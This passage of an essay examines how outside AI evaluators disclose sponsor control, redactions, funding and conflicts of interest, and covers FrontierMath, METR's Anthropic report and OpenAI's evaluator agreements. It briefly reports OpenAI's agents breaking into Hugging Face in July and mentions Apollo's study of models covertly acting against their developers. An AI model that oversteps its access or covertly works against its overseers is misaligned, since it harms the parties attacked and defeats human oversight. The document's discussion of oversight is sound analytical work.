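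A hold-out set of 50 problems can expose only large distortions. If a model can really solve about a quarter of such problems, chance alone could easily produce any score from 13% to 37%. Its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The hold-out set would therefore expose a model that had memorised many of the answers, but it might not expose a score inflated by five points. OpenAI would also still have the questions, and its mathematicians could in principle work out the answers.

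Epoch AI's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept that promise. Even if it did, it could still use the problems to compare versions of a model during development, which is a subtler way of inflating a score than training on them.

Nothing in this history shows that OpenAI misused the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score was genuine. The harm was that readers could not consider whether OpenAI had misused them. Until 20 December, readers did not know that OpenAI was involved. For some weeks afterwards, they knew about its support but not its access to the answers. These disclosure failures are separate from the faulty problems that Epoch AI later repaired.

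A proper statement in the first paper would have given the fee and then continued along these lines:

> OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owns the 300 problems at the core of this benchmark. It has access to the problems and their solutions, and has promised verbally, but not in writing, not to train models on them. We have not yet completed a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI cannot see. We can test any company's models and publish the scores, but we need OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Nat Friedman funded an earlier pilot. We told all contributors these facts before they began work.

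That statement would not have revealed any test problems or trade secrets. Epoch AI's contract did not allow it to print the statement, so it needed to secure permission during the negotiations. If a sponsor will not agree to be named in the paper, the evaluator should treat that as a reason to decline the money.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The same questions apply to embedded evaluators, who bring their own tests but work on the developer's systems and records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the company is developing three tiers of access.

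Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. This suggests that METR can approach employees without waiting for Anthropic to pick them. But encouragement is weaker than a right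 to speak to staff in private, which METR had proposed for all developers the day before Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can describe a redaction and say whether it thinks it was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Press accounts differ slightly on how the categories work. NDTV lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as things METR cannot see, while UA.News lists them as things Anthropic can have removed from a report. Both may be true, since a company might want to be able to redact restricted material that an evaluator saw by accident. The difference matters because an evaluator can tell readers about a redaction only if it knows that the evidence exists.

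SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A developer with a right of approval can suppress a critical review without outsiders learning that it existed. Anthropic reduced that risk by announcing the review in advance, so outsiders could now notice if it were not published. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

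Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they cannot, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. METR's refusal of fees fits that rule. It is less obvious how the rule applies to Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which has a commercial relationship with Anthropic. Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays either Faculty or SecureBio.

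Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Both arrangements give outsiders a desk and access inside the company, but Anthropic chose METR, and banks cannot choose their inspectors, as experts who spoke to Reuters pointed out. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks, according to one person familiar with them. An evaluator with fewer supporters and less money than METR might not have got the same terms.

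### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On 5 November 2026, three weeks after that announcement, METR published a report on Anthropic under an older, less generous agreement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work had begun well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it. The report is still the best available example of how redaction works when the evidence is sensitive and the finding is important.

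From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied internal data at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI systems help to build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than safeguards. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and records of how much code employees wrote, according to METR's summary, which the newsletter thezvi reproduced in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. These covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive.

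METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They thought most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

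The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had received, whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's announcement that it had submitted a full report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic then "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included the detailed description of the data and METR's analysis of shortages or technical obstacles that might slow progress. They also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speed-up.

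METR estimated that Anthropic's index of its own benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. This access gave METR stronger evidence of any speed-up than outsiders could have got from public models alone.

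METR saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would take effect within the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and it did not claim to be confident. Another expert with the same material might disagree. The public cannot follow the reasoning because Anthropic removed it, and METR admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. According to Infobae, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data.

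McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic had withheld the exact causes of the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger that METR was worried about. He thought this was the right decision but said Anthropic was still weighing the arguments. He also stressed that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

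The roadmap argument is serious. A detailed account of which research methods had worked best would be valuable to a less cautious company, and METR could hardly publish it without competitors reading it. But Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy here, so an outsider cannot tell which of them led to a particular cut. One way to find out would be to show the full report to a second expert body bound by confidentiality, which could check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether each redaction withheld something dangerous. thezvi goes further and suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

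METR's right to publish allowed it to release conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. In a companion review released the same day, it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", ETV Bharat reported. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a separate report on Anthropic's status under that policy.

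An unwelcome finding does not, however, prove that Anthropic had no influence. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A report that its research was moving twice as fast as before might alarm regulators and embarrass a chief executive who was calling for a slower pace, but it might also attract investors. It is therefore hard to say which findings Anthropic would have preferred, and readers should check the terms of the agreement before they take the result as reassurance.

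Earlier METR reports show that redaction need not leave readers so dependent on trust. In its 2025 review of the sabotage report, METR judged Anthropic's redactions "justified on balance" and confirmed that the public version marked them accurately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a one-sentence assurance that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Any evaluation report could include such a sentence. In November METR had to tell readers nearly the opposite, and it deserves credit for doing so prominently.

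### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In its announcement, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible. The parties agree on the scope of each engagement before work starts.

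Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might covertly act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. The team will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

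Under a separate rule for interviews, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team cut a safety test short to meet a deadline. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo cannot publish her account. It can still tell readers that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

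OpenAI has a reasonable case for a rule like this, because one employee's recollection can be wrong and a company should have a chance to correct it. But a right of reply would have met that need, since Apollo could have printed the engineer's account next to OpenAI's denial. The attestation rule instead lets OpenAI decide whether uncorroborated testimony appears at all. The rule will matter most for facts that nobody wrote down, which may include the embarrassing ones.

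METR will examine a single large training run and can set its own priorities within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring but have not settled its scope. Transluce has about six weeks to review the tests that OpenAI uses late in training to check how its models behave. It will have access to researchers who can supply context, but it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It intends to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

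Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will work with OpenAI's to monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some of the findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi remarked that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". If so, Goodfire's work would be second-party evaluation rather than an independent check on OpenAI's safety claims.

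METR's policy of taking no fee also covers its work at OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three. If it does, that would not discredit their work, but their reports should disclose the size and conditions of the payment. The terms on who controls the text are easier to compare.

| Arrangement | Developer's power over the text | What the evaluator may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
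| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Must approve publication | No separate right reported |
| Anthropic's middle tier | Redactions, but no approval | May dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto | May describe and dispute them |
| METR's report of 5 November | Could redact anything not public | Whether there were cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
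| Apollo at OpenAI | May request redaction of confidential material, and must attest to uncorroborated staff accounts | May explain how they affect its conclusions |

On paper, Apollo's position is stronger than SecureBio's but weaker than METR's at Anthropic. Much depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets "confidential", since the word covers most of what goes on inside a company. A ban on redacting findings for being unfavourable is useful, but OpenAI could obey it and still remove the evidence that made a finding persuasive.

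### Whether OpenAI's terms match its promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi welcomed the November agreements but argued that they do not fulfil this pledge. The engagements are short pilots. Evaluators have no access to Slack, the messaging service where much of the company's internal discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job.

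The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow, though he thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

The sharpest objections came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They had been closely involved in METR's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The newsletter thezvi reported that the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, but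 took no position on whether this was justified.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni saw these events himself, but he had just lost his job in a dispute with the company, and he saw the talks before they had finished. The case against the terms does not depend on his account, because the short engagements and METR's narrow assignment are in the agreements themselves.

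Justified or not, the dismissals could still affect the evaluations. An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over sharing information with outsiders may be careful about what she tells Apollo. An evaluator could partly offset this by asking OpenAI for a written assurance that staff can speak to the evaluator without penalty, and by publishing OpenAI's answer.

In announcing the terms, OpenAI said it had developed the procedures with input from the evaluators and wanted to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It said norms for embedded work were not yet standardised and described the four agreements as a first phase. It also said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

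That is a fair defence of starting with limited pilots. Evaluators handle material that thieves would want, and METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Anthropic also offers most of its evaluators much less than employee-level access, but it gives that access to one of them, while OpenAI so far gives it to none. OpenAI argues that the agreements satisfy the Accord, but that does not address the complaint about Altman's earlier and stronger promise, which its announcement left out. Transluce's return visit and the second METR assessment will be the first chances to see whether the pilots lead to wider access.

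### A model statement of sponsor control

Readers should not have to assemble terms like these from company announcements, newspaper reports and the complaints of former staff. An evaluator can put them on the first page of its report. The following example is for an invented evaluation:

> The developer paid us $180,000, 9% of our income this year, and gave us free use of its models, worth about $40,000. Neither depended on our findings. We wrote the test and own it, and we can use it on any company's models and publish the results. The developer saw ten sample questions on 3 March but has not seen the other questions or any answers. It chose the model version, which we tested for five weeks. We chose eleven employees to interview in private, and the developer refused two of them. It also refused our request for records of earlier tests. The developer saw our draft on 12 May and could require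 us to remove security details and customer data, but it could not block publication. It required six cuts. We think five were justified and one was not. The disputed cut removed evidence that our second conclusion depends on, so readers cannot check that conclusion.

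## The money, shares and jobs of outside evaluators

An evaluator's ties to a developer can extend beyond the contract for a single test. Some of the evaluator's donors may work for the company, some of its staff may have worked there, and its next project may depend on an invitation from the company. NPR reported that evaluators have no uniform set of rules for such conflicts. AEF-1 is the field's main attempt at one, but Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, criticized it in late 2026 as full of loopholes.

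### How each tie could bias a finding

A fee's influence depends on how much the evaluator would lose without it. An evaluator can risk offending a developer that supplies 3% of its income, but would probably have to dismiss staff if it lost one that supplied 40%. The usual cautionary example is the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work, and which approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

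Free computing can have the same effect as a fee without appearing in the evaluator's income. If a developer withdrew the free tokens that METR uses, experiments designed around them would stop. An evaluator should therefore report what the tokens would have cost at public prices.

Donations from a developer's employees are harder to judge. Employees often own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them money. That gives an evaluator that wants another donation a reason to go easy on the company. But an employee who worries about the company's safety practices may donate because she wants someone to be tough on it.

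Large donors can have the same interest on a bigger scale. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a forum discussion about early investors in Anthropic, one participant mentions wanting to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that gave $22.7 million to Epoch AI in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A donor who moves shares into a charity no longer profits personally when they rise. But the charity then has more to give away, so its grantees keep an indirect interest in the developer's success.

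Shares in the developer give an evaluator's staff a more direct interest, but a job offer may be worth much more. Suppose a tester earns $150,000 and owns $100,000 of the developer's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost her $5,000. A job with the developer at twice her salary would pay her an extra $150,000 a year.

An evaluator who used to work for the developer may still have friends there, own unsold shares or be bound by a promise of confidentiality. She may also be evaluating her own work, for instance if she helped design the safeguards being tested. Someone who left after a quarrel might be too harsh. Family ties raise similar problems, since a tester whose husband works for the developer benefits from his salary and probably from his stock in the company.

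The hope of future access to models affects even evaluators who take no money. METR's website lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download.

METR has been open about how this affects what it writes. In its Frontier Risk Report, it disclosed that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the four participating companies, though it stood by its conclusions. According to a reader who commented on the report, a footnote admits that companies could leave the exercise silently. The reader also claimed that METR avoided unflattering statements to preserve working relationships, which may be stronger than METR's own wording.

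These pressures do not always prevent criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. About three months later, Anthropic still let METR study its internal data for another assessment. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and continue working with it, but nobody outside METR can know which criticisms it decided not to make.

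### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and METR helped to launch it, according to METR's February 2026 progress report. Evaluators therefore had a large part in writing AEF-1, the standard they now apply to themselves. Three of its clauses deal with control and conflicts of interest.

Clause 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose model is under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", as quoted in Bak-Coleman's critique *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). A provider that owned the evaluator would plainly break this rule. It is less clear whether one that supplied half of the evaluator's income would, because the clause gives no percentage.

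According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations. Outsiders can then compare what an evaluator promised with what it did, but the value of that comparison depends largely on how demanding each organisation's policy is.

Under clause 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Question 3 under the clause covers equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Question 5 is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". As worded, the clause requires only disclosure, so an evaluator could answer yes to question 5 and still comply.

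Over 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. It also rules out any reward that depends on the findings and calls for evaluators to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools would probably break the condition on commercial business if the relationship is significant, even though AEF-1's rule on control might not cover it.

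The letter notes that Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1. It calls for conditions like these to be standardised and enforced, which implies that evaluators currently follow them by choice.

### How METR, Transluce and Apollo Research handle money

METR has the strictest donation rule of the three. It refuses money from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The phrase "at the direction of" rules out gifts that an employee makes through a charitable fund in someone else's name. Most of METR's money comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

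The ban does not cover investors who are not employees. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn. A company's early investor may have far more money at stake than most of its staff, so it is odd to refuse a junior engineer's $500 on principle and accept a large grant from such an investor. A practical defence is that the ban already cuts METR off from many potential donors, and a wider one might leave it without enough money to operate.

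METR promises to mitigate its staff's conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Its policy tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test can catch ties that a list of questions might miss. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what an outsider would think.

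Transluce accepts money from OpenAI and Anthropic employees that METR's donation rule would prohibit. These donations made up 38% of its revenue in 2025, with 32% from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. All were unrestricted and came from the employees' personal holdings. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026, when it last updated its policy.

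The percentages are a better disclosure than most evaluators offer, but they omit the number of donors. If one Anthropic employee gave the whole 32%, Transluce would have much more reason to worry about offending that person than if a hundred employees each gave a small amount. The figures also include only people who worked for a developer when they donated. A founder who left the company a month before donating and kept all her shares would not be counted.

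Transluce's staff and board members must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation of a particular system. They cannot evaluate a developer's systems if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent. For other conflicts, such as a past job, Transluce can choose between recusal and closer supervision. It also discloses with each evaluation whether it has received funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. Readers of its forthcoming work on OpenAI should therefore learn that employees of OpenAI's main rival have given Transluce much more money than OpenAI's employees have.

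Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as part of a thriving field modelled on larger, established industries. This makes some sense, because unpaid evaluators depend on donors, who have interests of their own, and an evaluator with many paying clients might be freer than one with a single benefactor. But financial auditing was already a large, established industry when Arthur Andersen failed as Enron's auditor, so paid evaluation needs rules on who chooses the evaluator and how much one client can pay.

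### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the movement of money and staff among AI companies, charities and the Forum's members in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the earlier of two posts he published on the subject within a week. He argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member and former chief operating officer had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another group, Guidelight, had once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

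Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that judged those companies. The comparison is fair about the funding, but less helpful for predicting the direction of any bias. Many of these donors fund evaluators because they fear AI is dangerous, which could push findings towards alarm. He answers that perception matters as well as actual influence, because the public will not trust oversight by evaluators whose independence it doubts.

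According to Bak-Coleman, people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He responded with a second post, complaining that the standard does not engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest and that about a third of its 39 references are self-citations. He then used real examples to illustrate the gaps he saw in the standard.

Bak-Coleman's clearest objection is that question 5 covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. In its November report on Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the question, which was literally correct, even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the report's own disclosures section, so this is evidence of a badly designed question, not of concealment by METR.

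The job talks were potentially a serious conflict of interest. METR was evaluating Anthropic just before a planned share listing that could be the biggest ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A new employee might reasonably have hoped for valuable shares. To judge the effect on the report, a reader would need to know when the talks began, what the evaluator worked on afterwards and whether a colleague checked that work.

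Two of Bak-Coleman's other examples concern past work. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and was listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says that Cunningham's earlier job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

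These examples show relationships that readers would want to know about, but they don't show that either man changed a finding. Hewitt's consulting was on a different subject from the later evaluation. Bak-Coleman's description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than his evidence.

He also objects that clause 2.2 bars the company under test, but not its rivals, from controlling the evaluator. His example is Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1's question 3 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still owns it, and that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control. The Forum's September letter would partly close the gap, because it rules out any frontier AI company owning or governing an evaluator. Aligning the standard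 with the letter would be a simple improvement.

Bak-Coleman illustrates conflicts involving families and donors with an invented case. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an evaluator. The charity that funds the evaluator belongs to their father, who has been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts. The general duty in clause 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts might, but only if the man recognised them as relevant. Specific questions are useful because people often fail to recognise relevant conflicts.

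### How the medical journals' form compares

Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which he says is about a page long. On the committee's disclosure form, which many medical journals use, authors must list all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and their other relevant interests from the past 36 months. Separate lines cover grants, consulting fees, payments for lectures, patents, board positions, shares and gifts of equipment or services. Authors must consider any organisation whose interests the paper might affect, which would include a competitor.

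On this form, Hewitt's consulting would have had its own line if it fell within the 36 months. Cunningham's job at OpenAI would have gone under a final, general heading for other interests. The METR evaluator's job talks would have gone there too, because the form has no specific question about future employment. Copying the form would give AEF-1 the look-back period it lacks, but each person would still have to judge whether to disclose a job offer.

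Journals differ on how far back disclosures must go. Bak-Coleman quotes the rule at *PNAS*, a general science journal, which covers the 48 months before submission. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and a person who left a developer five years ago may still own its shares. A sensible disclosure form would therefore ask about jobs over a fixed period and about all shares people own now, whenever they acquired them.

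The main argument for a lenient standard is that most experts have ties to AI developers. A rule that barred anyone who had worked for OpenAI in the past three years from evaluating the company might exclude the people best able to find its faults.

This defence works against broad bans, but not against disclosure, which excludes nobody, or against partial recusal. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, under which guideline panel members with ties to the maker of a drug or of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee suggest tests while colleagues decide which to run and how to score them. Some of the scoring needs statistical skill more than experience inside a developer, so more people could do it.

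### The Gujarat experiment

All these policies try to manage conflicts that arise because developers choose the evaluators or because people with an interest in developers fund them. A more ambitious approach is to change who chooses and pays the evaluators. The best evidence for this approach comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran in the Indian state of Gujarat.

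Gujarat required certain industrial plants to submit pollution audits by private firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer might hire a tester. Researchers studied 473 plants and left about half of them under this system. They randomly assigned auditors to the others and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

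Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives explained much of the difference, rather than a few dishonest firms.

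Accurate audits also gave the plants under the new system a reason to clean up, and they cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the usual spread in pollution readings.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the common pool alone. Repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who expects someone to check has less to gain by lying. AI test results would also be harder to check than a chimney's emissions, because they depend so much on the tester's effort, although a second team can at least test an exact copy of the model.

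### Changing who pays in AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, and companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the auditing market. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, argue that AI safety claims currently rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. METR has tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but the claim is close to true of unreleased models.

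The clearinghouse's weak point is that developers choose whether to take part, so one that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law or a large customer required an accredited auditor. The authors also worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more vulnerable to partisan influence, which could affect the clearinghouse too. Random assignment would help, since an official under political pressure could not easily steer a friendly auditor to a favoured company. But there are only a handful of capable evaluators, and some specialise in one kind of risk, so the choice might be between only two or three.

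A pooled fund can start without a government. A 2025 plan for funding AI assessments, published by Tech Policy Press, argues for creating trusted AI assessors before a disaster. Its model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of associations that boiler owners formed in the nineteenth century. AI developers could likewise pay into a shared fund according to their size. The fund would have to commit its money for several years, so that no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding the next payment. Even then, the fund could not make a developer give evaluators access.

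A cap on income from one client would suit a field in which evaluators still negotiate their own fees. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when a firm gets more than 15% of its fees from one publicly important audit client. A hard 15% limit for AI evaluators would prevent dependence on a single developer but not on the industry. Transluce's policy names seven frontier developers, and seven clients at 15% each could supply an evaluator's whole income. The cap would also have to count donations from developers' employees. More than 30% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees, although Transluce took no money from Anthropic itself.

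Unlike a pool or a cap, a cooling-off period deals with jobs. It makes people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers recently worked on that company's audit while at the firm. A similar rule for AI could make a developer's former employees wait a year before evaluating it, and make evaluators wait before joining a developer they had tested.

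The wait before joining a developer would be more useful, because it would weaken the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also have a bigger drawback. Developers generally pay much more than nonprofits, and young researchers might avoid evaluation altogether if it closed off the best-paid jobs for a year. A narrower rule, which would keep most of the benefit, would require anyone who begins talking to a developer about a job to tell her manager that day and stop working on that developer's evaluation. A colleague would then recheck her work since the last independent review.

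It is not yet settled who would decide whether an evaluator met such rules. The European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on the matter, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have.

### A disclosure statement with figures

Until arrangements like these exist, readers depend on what evaluators tell them. Suppose that Larkfield, an invented nonprofit with an income of $8 million in 2026, tests a model for an invented developer called Corvane. Its report could include this statement:

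> Corvane paid us $400,000 for this evaluation, 5% of our 2026 income, in full before we started. It also gave us free use of its models, worth $600,000 at public prices, and we used two-thirds of that for other research. Fourteen Corvane employees donated $960,000 (12%), and one of them gave $700,000 of it. People who had left Corvane within the past three years donated $240,000 (3%), and employees of its competitors donated $160,000 (2%). The Elmgate Foundation gave us $2.4 million (30%). Its founder owns Corvane shares and declined to tell us how many. We know of no ties between our other funders, who supplied the remaining 48%, and any AI developer. Nine people worked on this evaluation, and none owns shares in an AI developer. One left Corvane 14 months before we began. She wrote software for the tests but did not score any results. In the fourth week, another started talking to Corvane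 about a job. He told us the next day, and we took him off the project. A colleague who had not seen his scores marked his 60 transcripts again and changed four, three of them towards a more dangerous rating. A third tester's sister works in Corvane's legal department. We kept this tester on the project because she marked only questions with fixed answers. A member of staff whose husband owns about $90,000 of Corvane shares took no part. We hope to test Corvane's next model, but Corvane will decide whether to invite us and has made no promise. A board member with no ties to any AI developer approved these arrangements on 9 October 2026.

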